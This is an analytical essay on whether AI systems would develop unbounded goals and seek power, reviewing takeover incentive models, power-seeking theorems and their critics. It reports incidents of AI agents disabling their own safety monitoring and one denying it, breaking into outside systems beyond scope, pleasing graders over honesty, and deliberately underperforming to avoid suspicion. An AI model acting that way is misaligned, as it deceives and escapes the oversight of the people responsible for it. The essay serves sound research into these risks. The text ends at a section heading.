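Developers train a language model to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. They do not write a goal into the model the way a programmer would write a utility function. If the finished system has goals, they are a by-product of training, and people have to infer them from its behaviour.

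Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay from about 2022, describes a modest sense in which a machine can have an aim. The chess computer Deep Blue worked out where each move might lead and chose moves that fitted into a plan ending in checkmate. It didn't need to have feelings about checkmate. An assistant with a web browser and access to its user's bank account could aim at "a great TV for a great price" in the same way, by choosing clicks, emails and payments that lead to that result. This aim ends when the television arrives, whereas Step 1 of the argument requires some powerful systems to have aims that never end.

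### When trying to take control would be rational

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out what would have to be true of an AI system for trying to take over the world to make sense from its own point of view. The system must be able to search for plans, compare them and carry them out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that ability. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without using any such planning to choose its own next action. The system's choices must also be consistent over time, unlike those of a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. It must also consider plans for taking over. Someone fetching coffee doesn't normally consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if it came to mind.

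The usual argument for why an AI system would seek power is that power helps to bring outcomes about, so the system must care at least partly about outcomes in the world. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful. For example, if a system's only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes longer than that doesn't help. The faster a system could take control, the shorter the time horizon its goals need to have.

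Neither condition mentions unbounded goals. Limits come in through the incentives, which Carlsmith breaks into five factors. If they are all amounts on one scale, the system prefers its best plan for takeover to its best peaceful plan when

$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > N$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *A* is the value it places on having taken over, and *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. Carlsmith calls *I* inhibition, and an aversion to stealing is an example. *F* is how bad a failed attempt would be, and *N* is the value of the best peaceful alternative.

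Suppose a system with a limited goal can get 90 per cent of what it wants peacefully, so that *N* is 90 and *A* is 100, and failure carries no penalty. Attempting a takeover makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the system also dislikes the necessary deception by 20 points, it will not try at all, because even certain success is worth only 80. Now suppose its goal is unbounded and control of the world is worth 90 million. A chance just above one in a million is then enough, and the 20-point dislike of deception makes almost no difference. A heavy penalty for failure could still deter this system. But an unbounded goal can make a poor chance worth taking, whereas a system with a limited goal will try only if takeover is easy and has little downside.

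Most systems would probably care about more than one thing, which also favours the peaceful plan. In Carlsmith's example, somebody wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world to make sure the paperclip exists would take them away from their family for a month, so they stay at home and accept a slight doubt.

### Routes to an unbounded goal

People will want AI systems for long jobs, such as running a company, and training for those jobs rewards plans whose benefits come late. Carlsmith expects such systems to care about outcomes at least as far off as the end of the job, such as a year's profit. But he thinks the classic arguments are generally weak on how far into the future AI systems will care about outcomes. They often rely on the assumption that a system will care about the whole future, which training for year-long jobs does not directly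 support. Developers could deliberately train a system to care about the whole future, but it is unclear whether they would.

A reward can also have no upper limit. A system rewarded for profit, or for the time users spend on a website, always scores higher by getting more of it. If the system learns to pursue that quantity for its own sake, its goal is unlimited in amount. The goal may still be limited in time, because training consists of episodes, each a single attempt at a task, and the score covers only what happens within the episode.

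A system may learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so both goals led to the same behaviour. This kind of mistake can also replace a bounded goal with an unbounded one. On a level with no end, an agent trying to get the coin would stop once it had it, but an agent trying to move right would run for ever.

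Mistakes by human judges can have a similar effect. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers and is wrong about five of the questions. A system that answers honestly gets 95 good marks, while a system that gives whatever answer the judge will believe gets 100. Training therefore favours deceiving the judge wherever the judge is wrong. Cold Takes expects powerful systems to develop aims that are both unintended and ambitious in this way, assuming that developers keep pushing for more autonomy and take no specific countermeasures. Most of the ambition comes from those assumptions, because the aim of getting a good mark is unintended but small, and it ends once the mark is given.

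Human writing is another possible source of unbounded goals, since it has many characters who want all the money or power there is. A model that played such a character while it had access to real bank accounts could do serious damage, whether or not the goal counted as its own.

### Why finite tasks might produce finite aims

All of these routes face the difficulty that training tasks end. Nothing that happens after an episode affects its reward, so training doesn't directly reward a system for caring about what happens later. An agent that spends part of each episode preparing for the next century will score lower than one that only does the task. Developers also tend to penalise wasted computation, which discourages endless checking. A far-reaching goal would therefore survive training only if it earned at least as much reward within each episode as simpler habits do.

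A goal that extends beyond the training period could go undetected during training. A system might care about its influence ten years from now and recognise that scoring well in training today is the way to get it. It would then do the same work as a system that cares only about today's score, and training would reward both equally. So finite training makes finite goals the simpler guess, but it doesn't rule out unbounded ones.

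A second reason to expect limits is that people rarely mean their instructions literally, as with the cup of tea. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people understand such requests, so they have ample opportunity to learn the unstated limits on them.

Carlsmith makes a related point, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, about arguments that begin with "most possible goals". Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to fail, because engineers chose its arrangement. Similarly, if developers can select the goals they want, it matters little that most conceivable goals would favour takeover. Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question whether they can.

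### Experiments on long tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to a limit stated in their instructions. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 100-step, text-only simulations, and ran each simulation ten times per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its blood sugar. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and a random change then raised or lowered the quantity. The model earned a point for every unit it consumed, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of the difference. It could see its points and the full history throughout.

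Both models mostly succeeded at managing one quantity, but when they had two, they often did well for a while and then let one increase unchecked. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then went on adding to the second until it was 232 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step and finished nearly 11,000 units over the target. Near the end, it was earning about 325 points per step for consumption and losing about 110,000 per step for exceeding the target.

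In a different simulation, the model could divide ten units between two running totals at each step. Additions to a total were worth less as that total grew, and the model was penalized if the totals became unequal. From the eleventh step of one run onward, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total. By the last step, it was gaining about one point from this choice and losing 460. Performance improved when the instructions mentioned the need for balance, but the failures still occurred.

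This looks like maximisation without a stopping point, but it made the score worse, so it cannot have been an effective way of pursuing it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may fall back on "more is better" when they are uncertain, which would support step 1. Or they may copy the pattern in their own recent output, for example by writing 40 after 25, 30 and 35, which requires no goal. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also gives no overall failure rates, so it shows that runaway behaviour happens in these models but not how common it is.

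Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of AI systems are consistent enough to count as pursuing a wrong goal. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for entirely inconsistent ones.

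The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. In every setting, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty explains part of this, because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were much less coherent but about as accurate.

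Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimising program step by step. As size increased, the models' ability to head for the right target improved faster than their ability to stay on course. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world usually can't take an action 32 times and average the results.

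Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against step 1 because, on Carlsmith's account, a takeover is worth attempting only if the system will stick to its plan. Two things weaken this inference. First, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while variance falls. If total error falls from 40 to 10 while the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, variance falls from 20 to 8. The model's failures are less coherent, but it is much more reliable overall. Second, all the main tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is a poor statement of what people want, systematic errors would come to dominate as models improve.

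The two studies seem to disagree, since Pihlakas and Kuriakose insist that their models did not simply become incoherent. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model runs the balancing task twice. In one run only the first quantity goes 200 units over, and in the other only the second does. Averaged across the runs, each quantity is 100 over, and half of the squared error counts as variance. Each run is a clear runaway, but the model has no steady preference for either quantity. A system can therefore be dangerous within a single run without having a goal that persists across runs. The models in both studies are several generations old, and neither result is much evidence of how long a current system can stick to a plan.

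### Learning to please the grader

More direct evidence about learned goals comes from research on reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of whatever grades its work and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want.

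The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If a style appears in 80 per cent of programs when the grader likes it and in 30 per cent when only the users do, the gap of 50 points measures how much more the model follows the grader's preference than the users'.

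The swap is necessary because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. Putting the preferences in documents instead of the instructions also makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

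They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In the most striking test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The behaviour of a model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

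Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue something its developers did not intend, and more training can make this worse. However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

Reward-seeking is also not the same as having an unbounded goal. A model that wants only a high mark on its current task has a very limited goal. A model might instead want high marks because they protect it from modification or bring it influence later. Højmark and colleagues distinguish these cases in principle, but their measurements do not separate them, because both kinds of model respond to the grader in the same way. The two differ once the grader no longer has power over the model, because a model with later plans then has no reason to keep behaving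 well. The first kind could also be dangerous if it came to value the total of all its future marks, because it would then gain from taking control of the grading.

### Why some traits spread in training

Whether future systems have such goals depends on what training selects for. *Physics of RL* offers a small mathematical model of this, and *Physics of RL* takes as its example the habit of reasoning about the grader. If *p* is the chance that an attempt at a task involves such reasoning, *s* the average reward when it does and *l* the average reward when it doesn't, the expected reward is

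$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

When *s* is larger than *l*, training raises *p*. But the model also gets better at the task itself, which raises *l*, and *l* may catch up with *s* before the habit has spread. This often happens when there is only one type of task. When there are many, the model has to learn the skills for each type separately, while reasoning about the grader helps with all of them. In simulations, a rarer habit therefore needed more varied training to take over. The result depends on strong simplifications, including the assumption that every attempt either involves the habit or doesn't.

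Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij is the lead author, and his co-authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They argue that developers need to know which pressures make misaligned traits more common before they can deal with the root cause. They tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

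The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that such changes are predictable. It uses an equation from population genetics to forecast the spread of a behaviour from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much extra reward it brings. The report fits one constant to a single training run and compares the predictions with results from 318 runs. Forecasts based on both quantities were better than those based only on how common the behaviour was at the start.

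Suppose the odds of a behaviour grow by 1 per cent with each batch of training. A behaviour that starts in one attempt in 100 reaches half of all attempts after about 460 batches, and one that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes about 925. If the rarer behaviour earns enough extra reward for its odds to grow by 2 per cent per batch, it takes only about 465. So a very low starting rate gives little protection against a highly rewarded behaviour.

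The same process can spread good traits. OpenAI reported that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved models on a range of other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model with 100 steps of training. The results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

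For an unbounded goal to spread in this way, it would have to earn more reward than a bounded one during training. On a hard task, a system that keeps looking for ways around obstacles probably earns more than one that gives up, but it earns nothing extra for caring about what happens after the task. Selection therefore gives a fairly good reason to expect persistence within tasks, and a much weaker one to expect goals that extend beyond them. Training on longer tasks could change this, because a general concern with its future position might help a system more when it has more to plan for. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research lists whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default as one of its central research questions, and longer training tasks as one of the trends it wants to study.

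### Persistence within a task and goals that outlast it

Several incidents in 2026 fit the expectation that AI systems would be persistent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

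In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be a benign kind of over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, makes a similar judgement about an OpenAI agent that left a security test in July and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had relaxed some of their usual restrictions, and in Brinsa's view they had not developed a political agenda.

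The limit these agents lacked was on scope. They treated other people's computers, or their own monitoring, as fair means to an end, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the end itself went beyond the task. This matters for step 1, which requires systems that keep pursuing more.

An agent's behavior after a job is finished or cancelled should show whether it has a goal that outlasts the job. Suppose an agent takes a password that it shouldn't have in order to fix a program. If its only goal is to fix the program, it has no use for the password afterwards, and no reason to continue if its user cancels the job. It will put the same effort into a new job, even one that requires undoing the old one. An agent with a goal that outlasts the job might keep the password for later. It might also do its current work slightly worse to get into a better position for the future, and the same goal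 would keep turning up in unrelated jobs.

Concealment alone does not show that an AI system has unbounded goals. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent might do this to protect a plan lasting years, but it might equally do it to avoid losing marks on a single task.

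People can also supply the missing time horizon. If a company tells an agent to increase the company's profits, gives it a memory and never ends the job, it has set an unbounded goal, and the agent only needs to be persistent for the goal to have its effect. The main protection is then the agent's understanding of the limits the company intended but did not state, which are the limits that failed in the 2026 incidents.

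## Why more resources and options serve most goals

In its weakest form, step 2 is the claim that resources and options are useful, which hardly anyone disputes. But people often use it to support something much stronger. The doubts that Thorstad raises about this rest on a distinction between three claims:

- *Goal realisation.* Power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
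- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal pursuit doesn't follow from goal realisation, because something that would help an agent achieve its goals may not be worth the effort of getting it. In a draft of *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, though he isn't at all likely to try to become one. The money is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail. Catastrophic goal pursuit requires a further claim about how far an agent would go to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, since a state may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

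*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that explaining goal realisation requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts, based on probability or on fit, don't support the dangerous versions of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Power as the average of what an agent could achieve

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, and it collects a reward that depends only on the state it is in. It weights later rewards by the discount factor γ, so a patient agent has a γ near 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

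In their main example, an agent starts at a junction with three one-way exits. The right-hand exit leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay on either or move between them. The left-hand exit leads to a room that also has two spots, but the agent can stay on only one. If it steps onto the other, it has to step back at the next move. The third exit leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can't leave.

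The right-hand room seems to give the agent the most power, and shutdown the least. Turner and colleagues define power so that this comes out true:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\*<sub>R</sub> is the discounted total reward that the agent would earn from state *s* if its reward function were *R* and it acted optimally. 𝔼<sub>R</sub> is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

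Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent gets a single number for ever, and its average is 1/2. On a right-hand spot it can choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. On the left-hand spot where it can stay, its power is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. The value is lower than 2/3 because, if the other spot is better, the agent can be there only every second step.

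If a room had *n* spots, all one step apart and all places where an agent could stay, its power would be *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one spot to two raises power by about 0.17, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only about 0.005. More options always raise power, but the gains soon become tiny, which is some reason to doubt that a tendency to keep options open would extend to taking everything.

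### Counting relabellings

These figures depend on which rewards go into the average. For an agent rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a definition of "most goals" that did not require guessing the agent's rewards. They take any list of rewards and assign the same rewards to the states in every possible order, with each order counting as one relabelling.

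Suppose that, for some list of rewards, the agent prefers the left-hand room. If we swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching right-hand states, the agent can earn on the right whatever it could previously earn on the left, so it now prefers the right. Each relabelling that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, which means at least as many relabellings favour the right as favour the left. The right-hand room also has an option with no match on the left, staying on the second spot, so for some lists of rewards strictly more relabellings favour the right.

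Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and the rewards 1 to 5 are assigned, one each, to the four spots and the shutdown state. Of the 120 possible orders, the agent goes right in 56, goes left in 30 and shuts itself down in 28, with ties in the other six. If the world had 999 other states where the agent could stay, shutdown would be best in only one order in 1,000.

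Turner and colleagues apply this to a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost kills the player if they go left. Going right is better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes.

How often the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on its patience. An agent with γ near 0 looks only at the next state. At the junction it has three possible next states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. It therefore shuts itself down in a third of cases, however many states lie beyond the other exits. Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that holds for every γ, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one. Their theorem for more ordinary environments, including Pac-Man, assumes complete patience.

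Seeking power can also be a detour. In one example, an agent can take either of two routes. The first gives access to three final states and a power of 3/4, while the second gives access to only two of those states and a power of 2/3. Yet the second route is optimal two-thirds of the time, because it leads more directly to the two states that both routes reach.

Another limitation is that the theorems concern optimal policies, which real agents rarely find. Similarly, anyone can choose the winning numbers in a lottery, but we wouldn't normally say that everyone has the power to win, because players don't know the numbers in advance. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

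### Whether the count predicts behaviour

The argument about human disempowerment requires more than a tendency to keep options open. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are. Thorstad observes that an agent could want this kind of power to help humanity or save the whales. He calls the problem premise shifting, because their theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, while the argument requires a claim about seeking control over people. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

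The best reply is that agents often have to compete for power. Tarsney describes an exception in which friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings just by asking. Each has complete power over the outcome. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power among people who want something else will therefore, to some extent, seek to reduce theirs. This reply works only if the agent and the people want incompatible things, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

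One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the two rooms have four spots between them, a patient agent with shuffled rewards enters Dreamland more than 99 per cent of the time. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make an agent harmless by teaching it about Dreamland. If it is unsound because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, and we can infer little from shutdown being a single state.

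A defender should, I think, accept that a sensible agent would ignore Dreamland.

The only states that matter are those that the agent's goal distinguishes. For a goal about the outside world, such as making paperclips, counting sheep is no better than being switched off. This reply is sound, but the claim now depends on the fact that people give machines goals about the outside world, and much less on counting states.

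Thorstad also argues that relabellings are "motivationally inert", meaning that they don't affect what an agent does. An agent that gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each left-hand spot and 1 for each right-hand spot shuts itself down. Most relabellings of its rewards would have it do something else, but it acts on the rewards it has. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, three-quarters of the relabellings of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

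The count may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which goal training has produced. If most of the neighbouring goals favour avoiding shutdown, a mistake in training could easily lead to one of them. Turner and colleagues accept that some relabellings are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

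The strength of this reply depends on how training goes wrong. Two of the mistaken goals in the previous section, pleasing the grader and running to the right, are close to the intended goals and do not look much like the result of random shuffling. Whether goals like these favour seeking power depends on the specific goal.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised a broader difficulty, the "wise fool problem". The theorems describe agents that are clever enough to overcome humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. In his later paper, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but the model gave up nothing by refusing, as with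 any ethical answer in conversation.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asking which choices this makes more likely. He finds that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He thinks these results give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

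The draft gives a statistical explanation for the bias against chance. An act with one certain outcome has a value equal to a single random number, which may be very high or very low. An act with 100 equally likely outcomes has a value equal to the average of 100 random numbers, which varies only a tenth as much. If the agent has only two acts to choose from, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has three or more, the certain act is more likely to have the highest value, and also more likely to have the lowest.

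The bias towards later choices comes from counting plans. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day for 30 days and must take exactly one. It has 30 possible plans, one for each prize, and only one of them takes the first prize. If the agent is equally likely to pick each plan and sticks to the one it picks, it will wait on the first day 29 times out of 30.

Neither bias clearly favours survival or wealth. If the agent is new and disruptive, keeping it running may leave more to chance than switching it off. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Even the bias towards keeping present desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

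Gallow's test is severe, however, because his random desires can concern anything about the world, including which act the agent chose. An agent might dislike taking a break from its calculations to seize resources, and under the test, that dislike is no less likely than a liking for it. Companies give machines much less varied goals, such as profits, clicks and working code, and money or computing power helps with most of them. The bias towards later choices will also often favour survival, because an agent that no longer exists makes no choices. Gallow accepts that this bias and a preference for survival may overlap in particular decisions.

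### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't value

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about states, and their claim about resources is a conjecture. The earlier *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can consume or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region, and it chooses the strategy that gives the highest total score.

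Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. The agent may still have a reason to use the region, because it may offer what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

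Some concern for the region may not prevent this. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, and *u*′ a score it can reach with them. Let Δ be the most that the region's own state can change the agent's score. Every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if

$$u' - u > \Delta$$

For example, if the extra resources raise the score elsewhere from 100 to 130, a concern worth at most 20 points doesn't protect the region, though one worth 40 might.

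If an agent's goal is unbounded, so that its score elsewhere can keep rising without limit as it gets more resources, a large enough gain will outweigh any fixed amount of concern. A cap on the goal also limits the possible gain, so a moderate concern may be enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

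If the region where people live has zero weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for the energy to be useful, the agent burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 in it. Suppose its inhabitants value the pattern 0110. The agent can burn the first bit and use the energy to change the last, leaving X111, which scores higher but destroys the pattern.

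Benson-Tilsen and Soares also apply the model to two reasons for optimism. They argue that abundant resources in space would not be enough to make a powerful agent ignore the Earth, because it could take both. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so one would have to show that collecting this energy uses more resources than it provides. They accept that an agent would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from seizure, but they think it is reasonable to assume this only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

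Thorstad finds the results about indifferent agents true but unsurprising. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little for their welfare. The model doesn't show that agents that do care would make trade-offs that go as far as disempowering humanity. Designers could give the human region a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. They could also multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it non-catastrophic, or by the square of that probability.

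The toy universe suggests that a large weight on the human region helps only if the agent values the right thing. The weight makes the agent care more about the number of 1s in the region, but the region's inhabitants care about the pattern.

Multiplying an act's value by the probability that it is acceptable has trouble with unbounded goals, because a large enough gain can offset a low probability. If the probability is squared, an act worth 100 with a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable scores only 1, but an act worth a million with the same chance still scores 10,000. Thorstad also suggests ruling out any act whose probability falls below a threshold. This works better because the size of the gain no longer matters, but the agent must estimate the probability well, even for acts nobody has considered before.

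### Power as a wider range of reachable outcomes

Tarsney looks for a version of the thesis that assumes less about the agent's world. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it can reach a larger set of lotteries from its current point in the tree.

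The agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney draws its utilities at random. He favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. He then considers four definitions of "larger" and asks how the agent would choose between two positions, A and B.

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and at least one more | is more likely to choose A |
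| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's range, with room to spare in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and at least one more | is at least as likely to choose A |
| Interiority after relabelling | a relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies inside A's range, with room to spare | is more likely to choose A |

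To illustrate inclusion, suppose B guarantees tea, while A lets the agent choose between tea and coffee. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and choose A. The rest prefer tea, which they can get either way, so they pick between A and B at random. On average, three in four agents choose A. To illustrate interiority, suppose there are three outcomes. In B the agent can give its favourite a 50 per cent chance, with 25 per cent for each of the others. In A those chances are 80 per cent and 10 per cent each. Every agent prefers A unless it values all three outcomes equally. To reach A, an agent that values only its favourite would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of getting nothing.

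Relabelling weakens the result because the extra options A offers may be useful only to agents that would have chosen A anyway. In Tarsney's example, B leads to a lottery that favours the first outcome, and A leads to a choice between two lotteries that both favour the second. Agents that prefer the first outcome choose B and those that prefer the second choose A, so the split is even despite A's extra options.

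These results give some support to the traditional list of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually also have had by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power may come close to expanding that set in every direction. This doesn't contradict Gallow, because the acts he considers lead to different outcomes, whereas in Tarsney's stronger results the better position offers everything the worse one does.

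Real choices are rarely so tidy, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. One might hope for a score that ranked every position by power and so predicted how random agents would choose. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can choose between two kinds of power:

- *A veto.* The agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
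- *A boost.* The agent can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a probability of 3/12.

An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth, so the veto is worth 1 to it and the boost only 11/12. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine, so the veto is worth 1/9 to it and the boost 1/4. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose the veto or the boost therefore depends on whether most agents are easily pleased or hard to please, which we can't tell without knowing more about their goals.

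Near-absolute power is the exception. The ability to bring about any outcome with a probability of 99 per cent is worth at least 0.99 to both kinds of agent. Hardly any other position could be worth much more, so the difference between the two kinds no longer matters much. However, the easily pleased agent could already get 1 from the veto, so it has no reason to take a risk for near-absolute power.

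### Patience and the chance of near-total success

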